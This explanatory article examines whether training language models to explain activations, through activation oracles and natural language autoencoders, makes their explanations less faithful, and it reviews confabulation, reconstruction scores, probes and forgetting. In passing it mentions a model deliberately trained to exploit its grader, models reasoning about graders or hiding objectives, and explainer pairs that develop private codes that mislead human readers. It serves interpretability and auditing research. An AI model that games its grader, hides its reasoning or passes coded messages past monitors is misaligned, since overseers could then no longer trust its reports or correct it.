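# Does training a language model to explain activations make its explanations less faithful?

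## How is a language model turned into a tool for explaining activations?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a series of layers that each add something to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. Partway through the layers, an activation carries much more than the identity of its token. It can encode the language of the passage, its tone, and traits of the person who seems to be writing, but people can't see any of this by looking at the raw numbers.

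Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside language models, has older tools for explaining activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as positive sentiment. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a weighted sum of entries from a learned dictionary, and someone then has to work out what each entry means. A more direct approach is to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, until it can take in an activation and describe it in words. This model is the explainer, and the model whose activations it reads is the target model.

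Explainers can confabulate, which means making specific, confident claims that are false or unsupported. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the target model was processing the first line of a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is nowhere in the text. Other explanations are true but shallow, because they either repeat the input or are so general that they would fit many other activations. The fine-tuning itself might be to blame, because a general-purpose model trained intensively on one unusual task may lose knowledge and skills that good explanations need. To judge whether it is, we need to know what the fine-tuning involves.

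### Putting a vector into a prompt

Researchers usually give the explainer an activation through a placeholder token in an ordinary text prompt. As the explainer processes the prompt, the software changes the placeholder's vector so that it carries the activation.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) gave its name to the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. It replaced the placeholder's vector entirely with the activation. In the version that Pan and colleagues published in 2026, the activation comes from layer 15 of the target model, near the middle, and goes in at layer 0 of the explainer, which gives the explainer as many layers as possible to process it.

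Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add the activation to the vector already at the placeholder, just after the explainer's second layer:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the explainer's own vector at the $i$-th placeholder, $v_i$ is the activation, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The formula rescales the activation to the length of the vector it is added to, so one explainer can accept inputs of very different lengths, including the difference between two activations. The team chose addition because replacing the vector had made the explainer's activations grow excessively during training. Their placeholder is a question mark, and the prompt also states which layer the activation came from.

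Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to replacing a token's vector with the activation at the explainer's input, but scaled the activation to be much longer than an ordinary token's vector. They guess that a long vector passes through the early layers nearly unchanged and reaches layers whose weights can already use it, though they had not studied the mechanism closely.

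Methods such as SelfIE and Patchscopes skip the fine-tuning and put the activation into an untouched copy of the model. Pan and colleagues call these methods brittle, because a mid-layer activation looks nothing like the vectors a model normally receives at its input. Their trained explainer beat SelfIE by about 76 percentage points at naming the famous person or character that a target model had secret instructions to imitate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also got nonsense from untouched copies when they used them as the starting point for their own training. Models have some ability to describe their activations without fine-tuning, but with current methods most of the skill comes from the fine-tuning.

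### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is an explainer that answers questions about activations. Each training example consists of activations, a question and the correct answer. Correct answers are hard to find because nobody can look up what an activation means. Pan and colleagues get around this by putting known information in the target model's input. They place an instruction such as "Behave like a pirate" before an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?" and record the target model's activations as it processes the text. Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes questions and answers about the instruction, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate." The explainer is given the activations and a question, and training raises the probability it assigns to the answer.

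If the explainer receives activations from the words of the instruction, it can learn to read off those words and nothing else. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore supplied only activations from the question that came after the instruction. These still contain information about the instruction, because a language model's attention mechanism carries information forward from earlier tokens. The whole dataset had 16,732 examples.

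Karvonen and colleagues, who coined the name "activation oracle" in December 2025, kept this dataset and added two other kinds of task. For the first, they turned seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a movie review is positive. For the second, they gave the oracle the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and trained it to produce up to 20 of the tokens just before or just after them. This second task needs no labels, so any text can provide examples. The full mixture had about a million examples. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on it took 10 hours on one high-end graphics chip, which is little computing by the standards of the field.

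The oracle showed some ability to go beyond its training tasks. In one test, the target models had been fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

These oracles are copies of the target model that Karvonen and colleagues trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead of retraining all the weights. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so the model computes with $W + BA$ instead of $W$. Removing the addition restores the original model. But an oracle needs the addition to explain activations, and the addition can change the model's behavior a lot. An oracle may therefore be unable to do something the original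 model could do, even though it still contains all the original weights.

### Natural language autoencoders

Planted answers limit an oracle's training to things researchers can arrange to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted a method without that limit. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that text alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation.

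Training begins with a supervised warm start. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and recorded the target model's activation at the last token. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 read each text and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. Claude had access only to the text, not the activation, so these summaries are guesses at how another model might interpret the text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that about 500,000 texts were used.

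After that the summaries play no further part, and reinforcement learning takes over. The verbalizer writes explanations of an activation, the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector, and an explanation earns more reward the closer its vector lies to the original. At the same time the reconstructor learns, by ordinary regression, to do better on the explanations it has just received. Both are working to reduce one quantity, the reconstruction error:

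$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

In this formula $h$ is an activation, $z$ is a text that the verbalizer $V$ writes for it, $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to recover $h$ from that text, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. To make the error readable, the team converts it into the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

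$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from ignoring the text and always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the error from guessing the average. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the NLAs in the paper to between 0.6 and 0.8.

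The loss contains no term for truth, or even for readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their FVE went up. In practice, the warm start and a KL penalty together prevent this. The KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that developers also use FVE to validate the NLAs they release. A high FVE is evidence that the text carries information about the activation, but it doesn't establish that each sentence in the text is true.

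### Why the explainer starts as a copy

Pan and colleagues always start the explainer as a copy of the target model. Both halves of an NLA also start as copies, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose activations it has to reproduce. The reasoning is mostly common sense. A copy already writes fluent English, and its upper layers already process the kind of vectors it will have to describe, so it has less to learn from fine-tuning. The explainer and the target need not match perfectly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs trained for one model lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned descendants of it.

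A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target model also starts with the target's knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. That training included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of such errors. None of these documents were in the NLA's own training texts, yet its explanations sometimes named the study. The team considers this a success, and for an auditor it is. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model trained on those documents, so its own weights already contained information about the study, and it is hard to be sure how much of the explanation came from the activation and how much from the verbalizer.

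The explainer starts as a copy of the target model, so the target model is the same as the explainer before fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore test what the explainer has forgotten by giving both models the same test and comparing the results.

People already rely on these tools. Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and NLA explanations pointed to a fixation on the user's supposed native language, which led the researchers to faulty training data. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes such use as now common and gives an example from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in which NLAs turned up cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its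 answer mentioned. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes it more urgent to have tools that inspect activations directly. Because single claims in NLA explanations are often wrong, Anthropic's auditors look for themes that recur across explanations and try to confirm them by other means.

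### Where forgetting comes in

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Explainers seem prone to it because a verbalizer gets the same prompt every time, with only the vector changed, and always answers in the same format of a few short snippets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar when they trained question-answering oracles. Some of their models were first trained to reproduce the text before an activation, on two or three million examples, and then to answer questions. On one evaluation, these models reverted to reproducing text instead of answering the question. This is the kind of damage people have in mind, though it may be better described as a persistent habit than as a lost ability.

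The worry combines two claims, that specialization removes general abilities from the explainer and that losing them makes its explanations false or shallow. These should be judged separately, because either can be true without the other. An explainer might lose the ability to write working code and still describe activations as well as before, if describing them never drew on that skill. Or damage to an explainer's general knowledge might make its explanations worse, while the training people actually do, especially with LoRA, causes too little damage to matter. So a drop in an explainer's score on a general test is not by itself evidence about its explanations, and a confabulation is not evidence of forgetting, since a model that has forgotten nothing can also confabulate.

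An explanation can be bad for many other reasons. Bazzani and Mossing list three reasons why something an auditor wants to know may be missing from an NLA's output: the activation may not contain it, the activation may contain it but mentioning it may not improve reconstruction, or the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. The warm start may also make explanations worse, because it trains the verbalizer, which has only one vector, to match summaries written with access to the whole text. This seems to train the verbalizer to fill gaps with plausible detail.

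An explainer can also infer too much. In its summary of the work on activation oracles, Anthropic describes a hypothetical target model that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle with practice at guessing demographics might make that inference itself. Its answer would be right about the user but unfaithful, because a faithful explanation has to be true of what the activation encodes. This error comes from an ability the oracle has kept, so protecting its general abilities would not correct it.

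## When is an explanation of an activation faithful, and how can that be checked?

Suppose a target model reads "Maria missed the last train, so she phoned her brother and". An explainer describes the activation at the final word as follows: "A story in English. A woman phones her brother after missing a train. She is stranded in Milan, late in the evening. The model expects her to ask for a ride, because 'last' rules out another train." This example is invented, but real explanations contain a similar mix of safe, odd and interesting claims.

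We can judge an explanation of an activation by several standards, depending on what we want from it. It is faithful if its claims are true of what the activation encodes. It has source support if the text the target model was reading supports those claims. It can also be useful to a reader, for instance by giving an auditor information missing from the transcript. Finally, it can be true of the computation that drives the model's behavior, which means that the causes it names are actual causes of that behavior.

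| Claim | Does the text support it? | Does the activation encode it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story in English | Yes | Almost certainly | Shallow: it fits countless other activations |
| A woman phones her brother after missing a train | Yes | Probably | Shallow: it only repeats the text |
| She is stranded in Milan | No | Only if the target model guessed Milan too | Confabulation, on the evidence of the text |
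| It is late in the evening | "Last train" suggests it | Unknown: the explainer may have made the inference | Plausible, but needs another check |
| The model expects her to ask for a ride | The text can't settle it | Unknown: the model's own continuations would be evidence | Informative if true |
| It expects this because "last" rules out another train | The text can't settle it | Unknown: one activation may not show what caused what | A claim about computation: change "last" and see |

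If the name Maria had led the target model itself to guess Milan, the Milan claim would be faithful even though the text doesn't support it. Researchers usually call such a claim a confabulation because they can see the text but not what the activation encodes.

Shallow claims are true, and their fault is that they are no use. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes a measure of how informative a claim $c$ is:

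$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

Here $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations for which the claim $c$ is true. "The model is processing text" is true of all of them and scores zero. A claim true of one activation in a thousand scores about 10 with base-2 logarithms. The measure penalizes vagueness but not repetition of the input. A word-for-word quotation is true of very few activations, so it scores high, even though an auditor who has the transcript learns nothing from it.

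Researchers use "faithful" to mean different things. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) applies it to single claims about the activation and explicitly excludes the later computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) applies it to the activation's role in producing the output, which is a much harder standard to meet.

### Checking claims against the text

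The easiest check is to give a language model the source text and ask it whether the text supports each claim in the explanation. Using checks of this kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations tend to get the theme right and the specifics wrong. For example, an explanation for a passage about a dynasty may make a claim about a king whom the passage never mentions. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of several neighboring tokens.

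A claim can pass this check even if the activation has lost the detail in question, and it can fail even if the target model did make the inference. The check can't test claims about plans or beliefs. The judge can also be wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to vet its test items. The judge rejected true descriptions when the question was worded strictly, and accepted a "time-traveling" adventure as a description of a "reality-shifting" one when it was worded loosely. When shown two true descriptions of the same conversation in both orders, it chose the same one only 28% of the time. Larger judges presumably do better, but a support score still depends on how strictly the question is worded.

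A better test for shallowness is to compare explanations of activations from two nearly identical texts. We could change "brother" to "sister" in Maria's sentence, run the target model again, and see whether the explanation changes to match. If it doesn't, it can't help anyone tell the two activations apart. We need several explanations of each activation, because a verbalizer normally samples its words at random and some differences will be accidental. However, an explainer that merely copies words from the input will always pass this test.

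### Whose knowledge is in the explanation?

Another control is to run the explainer with no activation, or with one from an unrelated text. If the explanation still includes "late in the evening", the explainer didn't need the original activation to produce that claim. The claim could still be true of the activation by coincidence.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran a demanding version of this control in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They used questions from earlier evaluations of explainers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. An explainer trained on the LatentQA data answered from the target model's activations, while an ordinary copy of the same model answered from the input text alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, both got 64% right on average, and the untrained method Patchscopes got 38%. With Ministral-8B, the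 text-only copy got 68% and the explainer got 61%. A good score on these questions is therefore not evidence that an explainer has found anything in the target model beyond its input.

An explainer could get such a score by text inversion, which means recovering the input from the activations and repeating it, or answering from it, instead of interpreting how the target model processed it. To test whether this would be enough, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text, then gave only the recovered text to an unmodified copy of Llama. Llama's average was again about 64%. Inversion would therefore account for the explainers' scores, but this doesn't prove that they work that way.

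To test whether the explainer was using its own knowledge or the target model's, the team then taught a target model, but not the explainer, facts about invented people, such as their country and favorite food. When the facts fitted the associations of each person's name, the explainer got the country right 72% of the time. For a second target model, the team shuffled the facts among the people, and the explainer's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers about this model matched the original facts, which the model had never learned, better than the shuffled facts it had been taught. With fantasy names and fantasy facts, the explainer scored zero on every question.

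The team also did the reverse, teaching the fantasy facts to the explainer but not to the target model. A faithful explainer should have scored zero, because the target model's activations didn't contain those facts. The explainer scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question.

I would put more weight on the stereotyped answers than on the zeros. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear classifier trained directly on the target model's activations got only 18% to 38% right. The facts may have been barely readable from the activations, in which case no explainer could have reported them. With so few possible answers, some of the 12% to 45% could also be guesswork. Explainers can sometimes draw on more than the input and their own knowledge, since an activation oracle sometimes named the secret word that a fine-tuned target model was withholding.

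But the experiments make forgetting harder to interpret. If an explainer gets some of its right answers from its own knowledge, fine-tuning that erodes this knowledge would lower its score without making it worse at reading activations, and might even remove some confabulations.

### What a good reconstruction shows

Developers judge NLAs by their reconstruction scores because, as Anthropic acknowledges, nobody can check directly whether an explanation is accurate.

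This substitute can be badly misleading. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers replaced the warm-start summaries with entirely implausible statements and then trained the NLA as usual. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the ordinary version, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

A short proof in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes the general point. Take any NLA with verbalizer $V$ and reconstructor $R$, and let $\sigma$ be a rule that swaps texts one for one, for instance by exchanging "trademark" and "copyright" everywhere. Apply the rule to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading:

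$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The round trip is unchanged, so every reconstruction score is too, but a person reading the explanations now sees trademark cases described as copyright cases. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof doesn't show that training produces such swaps. The warm start and the KL penalty both push explanations toward ordinary English, and among the NLAs that people actually train, better reconstruction could still accompany better explanations.

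Dingeto measured how much the score depends on particular claims in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The method is to change one claim in an explanation $z$ to a false alternative, leave everything else alone, and see how far the score falls:

$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with claim $c$ falsified, and $\tilde r$ is a reconstruction score on which 0 is the level of mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but falsifying a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 specific claims Dingeto tested. Paraphrasing an explanation lowered the score only slightly, whereas masking its content words made the score collapse, so the reconstruction seems to depend on the explanation's gist.

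This result means that the score would have been nearly the same if the claims had been false. It doesn't mean that 98% of them were false, because a claim can be true even if the reconstructor doesn't use it. Dingeto also regards the 2% as a lower bound, because the method is insensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Dingeto studied a small artificial setting where every text came from a template, so the true content of each activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstructor relies on. Swapping in an independently trained reconstructor exposed them. The share of claims in the coded positions that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. *On the Monitorability of Natural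 Language Autoencoders* reports a similar swap on two released NLAs, which found signs of private conventions in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

Šekrst and Geld make a philosophical objection that would apply even to an NLA with no private codes. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state, which may be enough to reconstruct it, and the second characterizes what the state does. In the limiting case, someone could delete the second claim, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the reconstruction score. So the score can support the identifying claim without providing any evidence about the characterizing claim, which is usually what an auditor wants.

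They find some support in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who removed single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the topic hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that closeness to the topic would predict this ordering as well as truth does. The trends were noisy, and all the claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

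### Reading the same activation another way

A linear probe can test what an activation encodes without putting it into English, which helps to distinguish a bad explainer from an uninformative activation. If a probe can recover a fact but the explanation omits it or gets it wrong, the explainer is at fault, and forgetting may be the cause. If no method can recover the fact, restoring the explainer's abilities won't help.

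Dingeto's probes recovered specific facts from the Qwen activations about 6% of the time, after correcting for chance, and the gist about 18% of the time. Dingeto concludes that the specifics are mostly missing from the activation, so the verbalizer has little information to draw on when it supplies them. That may be too strong, because the model's output layer picked up such specifics when predicting the next token. A safer conclusion is that the specifics are hard to read with a linear probe.

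In other cases the activation contains the information, but the explanation omits it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gave target models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then reran them without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and their readers recovered little of the information. Dingeto also trained a small target model, Pythia-160M, to keep chosen facts easy for probes to read, but a new verbalizer still stated those facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time.

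A probe can only test for information that somebody thought to look for and had labeled examples of, so it can't replace an open-ended explanation. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but the target model may never use it.

### Can a reader do anything with it?

Usefulness is easier to measure, because we can give someone the explanation and see what they get right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* did this with language models standing in for human readers. For each conversation it had a short true account and up to eight fluent rivals, each with one or two claims changed. A reader ranked the accounts using either the NLA explanation or the transcript. Since the rivals are edits of the true account, a clever reader can sometimes spot the original with no evidence at all. The study therefore repeated each test with evidence from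 a different conversation, and defined the gain from the right evidence as

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_{\text{shuffled}}}{1 - A_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

where $A$ is the share of rivals ranked below the true account, and $A_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the same share with the wrong conversation's evidence. A gain of 0 means that the evidence added nothing, and a gain of 1 means that the ranking became perfect.

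A language model gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B when it read the explanations, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the transcripts. On an easier task, where the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the explanations gave gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. So the explanations usually contain enough to identify the conversation but too little to identify the right facts about it. An activation oracle's descriptions gave a gain of 19% on the harder task, though the oracle's prompt was only a generic request to describe the text, and it read a layer it had not been trained on. Each explanation also came from a single activation near the end of a conversation, which may not hold every detail, so the explainers may not have caused all of the loss.

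The natural way to test a claim about what drives behavior is to change the supposed cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a large collection of such tests, built from real conversations. In one of them, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused it.

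The team then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each of 1,294 proposed edits would change Gemma's behavior. Opus always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen edit that changes behavior above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.810 with the oracle added, 0.808 with the NLA and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit from these tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA.

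Both kinds of bad explanation led Opus to wrong answers in individual cases. Gemma once filled in a Twitch channel name, "xqc", by copying a default value from an unrelated tool. The NLA explanations at that point were about listing famous streamers, which led Opus to the wrong cause. In another case, the word "crew" caused Gemma to turn a headline about a TV star who "gave the crew more than expected" into a story about charity. The explanation at that word was about a 1960s TV show in general, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the word would make no difference. The NLA helped in other cases, but the gains and losses roughly canceled out. The NLA output explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behavior.

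This test is hard to pass because the cause is always somewhere in the transcript, and a strong model can often find it there. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the activation may therefore add nothing beyond what the transcript shows. The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing exercises where researchers had trained an odd behavior into the target model and the concept that would reveal it appeared nowhere in the prompt.

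Researchers can also test explanations by changing the activation. *VERS* (2026) edited an NLA explanation of a reasoning model's state to include doubt, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added a small multiple of the difference to the model's activation. The share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt rose from 8.8% to 35.1%, whereas adding a random vector of the same length gave 6.5%. The words in an explanation therefore correspond, at least roughly, to directions that affect the target model's output. But the experiment added doubt to states that had little of it, so it can't show that the original explanations of those states were true.

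### Explanations as hypotheses

Defenders of NLAs can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that auditors can learn from an explanation with several wrong details if they treat it as a hypothesis, as Anthropic's auditors did with Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues criticize the approach but also call it promising.

Šekrst and Geld answer that this approach is most reliable for the claims where people need it least. Researchers can test a hypothesis about ordinary behavior, but they can't look up whether a production model secretly believes it is being evaluated or is hiding an objective. Šekrst and Geld suggest that developers report the error rate on claims that can be checked and treat it as a minimum for claims that can't. This seems a sensible working assumption, but the two rates may not be related.

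Karvonen and colleagues question whether the tools are needed to come up with hypotheses. They described four behaviors from the NLA paper without giving the causes, and asked two older Claude models to guess them. In every case, the cause in the NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models. The test also covered only known behaviors, and the researchers agree that the tools have a use in scanning thousands of transcripts for behaviors that nobody has noticed.

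In a blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence. They add that most case studies in Anthropic's published model assessments lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so readers generally can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

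## How much do language models forget when they are fine-tuned?

Language models trained heavily on one task often get worse at others, though the size of the loss varies a great deal. The case against specialized explainers starts from this effect. In the largest comparison of released models, a model typically lost the ability to answer about 8% of the test questions after a round of training. One model trained heavily on mathematics lost more than half of its earlier knowledge.

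### Why training on a new task can damage an old one

A language model uses the same weights for many tasks. Training it on a new task changes those weights to reduce the error on that task, regardless of how the changes affect its performance on the others.

A toy model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can cause forgetting. The model multiplies two input numbers by its weights and adds the results. For the old task, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the model gets with weights of (1, 1). For the new task, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3, but the model outputs 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it raises the first weight and leaves the second, whose input is 0, unchanged. Training ends at weights of (3, 1), which give the right answer on the new task but raise the output on the old task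 from 2 to 4.

Each training step changes the old output by

$$\Delta y_{\text{old}} = \eta\,(t - y_{\text{new}})\,(a \cdot b)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t - y_{\text{new}}$ is how far the new output still falls short of its target, and $a \cdot b$ measures how much the inputs of the two tasks overlap. If the old input were (0, 1), the overlap would be zero and the new training would do no harm.

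Weights of (3, −1) would have solved both tasks, so the model had enough capacity for both. Training on the new task alone did not find them because nothing pushed the second weight down. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new data, would push it down.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in a real network in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a language model on one set of questions and then on another. Early in the second round of training, the direction that improved the new task was opposite to the one that improved the old task.

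### Counting what a model has lost

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with the versions their developers had started from. They gave both versions the same questions, from about 100 tests and subtests. They define forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly after it, and they count changes from wrong to right separately.

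An average score hides forgetting when gains offset the losses. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, 8.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers went from right to wrong and 8.9% went from wrong to right. Its average score rose by only about one point, although roughly one answer in six had changed. This matters for explainers because a verbalizer that forgets one dynasty and learns about another will still do worse on a passage about the first.

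Most of the tests are multiple choice, so some of the changes are luck. The team subtracts an estimate of these:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

Here $F$ is the raw share of questions that went from right to wrong, $k$ is the number of options, and $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$ are the average scores before and after training. The fraction estimates the share of answers that were lucky guesses before training. On a four-option test where the model scores 70% both before and after training, this fraction is 10% and the whole correction is 3 percentage points.

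That correction is probably too small. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses on the other 40% both times. It has forgotten nothing, but luck alone will turn 7.5% of its answers from right to wrong, and the formula removes only 3 of those 7.5 percentage points. It removes too little because it treats a lucky guess as no more likely to fail the second time than any other right answer. The lower figures in the study may therefore be partly noise. However, Harmon and colleagues compared their measure with a stricter one, which counted only answers that agreed across repeated runs, and found the same trends.

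The table gives their corrected figures for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so that size doesn't confuse the comparison.

| Training | Model | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 | 8.2% | 11.0% |
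| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning, large and varied dataset | OpenThinker3 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Reasoning, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning, large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2 | 28.8% | 4.2% |

OpenMath2 is the model that lost more than half of its knowledge, since its starting model's accuracy was only 54.5% after the same kind of correction.

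Forgetting varies by subject. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 could no longer answer 25.3% of the questions in a category called "culture" and 20.6% of those in "knowledge", but only 5.9% of those in science and technology. The "culture" label is too broad, since the category consists of one test about sports and one about movie recommendations. Still, the pattern is a bad sign for explainers, which often have to name particular people, works and events.

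Larger models usually forget less. After instruction tuning, the coding version of Qwen2.5 forgot 13.0% of the questions at 3 billion parameters and 8.4% at 32 billion. The s1.1 models forgot 7.7% at 7 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. Size made little difference after further pretraining on code, where models forgot 6.8% at 3 billion and 6.4% at 32 billion. The released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B are toward the small end of this range of sizes.

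### Which kinds of fine-tuning do the most damage?

Narrow training data is the clearest warning sign of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning models trained on one or two subjects forgot more and gained less than those trained on a mixture. The models also differed in their starting points and in how much data their developers used, so this was not a controlled experiment.

It is hard to say how narrow an explainer's training is. A verbalizer's prompt and answer format never change, but its activations come from texts on many subjects, so its explanations have to cover topics as different as history, code and cooking. This variety might protect its factual knowledge better than training only on mathematics would. It would do less to protect abilities that the explanations never use, such as following an unusual instruction or writing a long argument.

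Models trained on little data forgot little, whatever the subject. Among models trained on a lot of data, Harmon and colleagues found no clear relationship between the amount of data and forgetting, and the content of the data seemed to matter more. The number of training examples used for explainers ranges from under 17,000 for LatentQA to about a million for activation oracles.

A more general predictor is how far the model's outputs have moved. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured the distance between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ on prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

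$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the KL penalty is based on. It is zero if the two models give every answer $y$ the same probability, and it grows as the fine-tuned model makes the original model's usual answers less likely. Calculating it requires no data from the old tasks, which is useful because nobody could list everything a language model can do.

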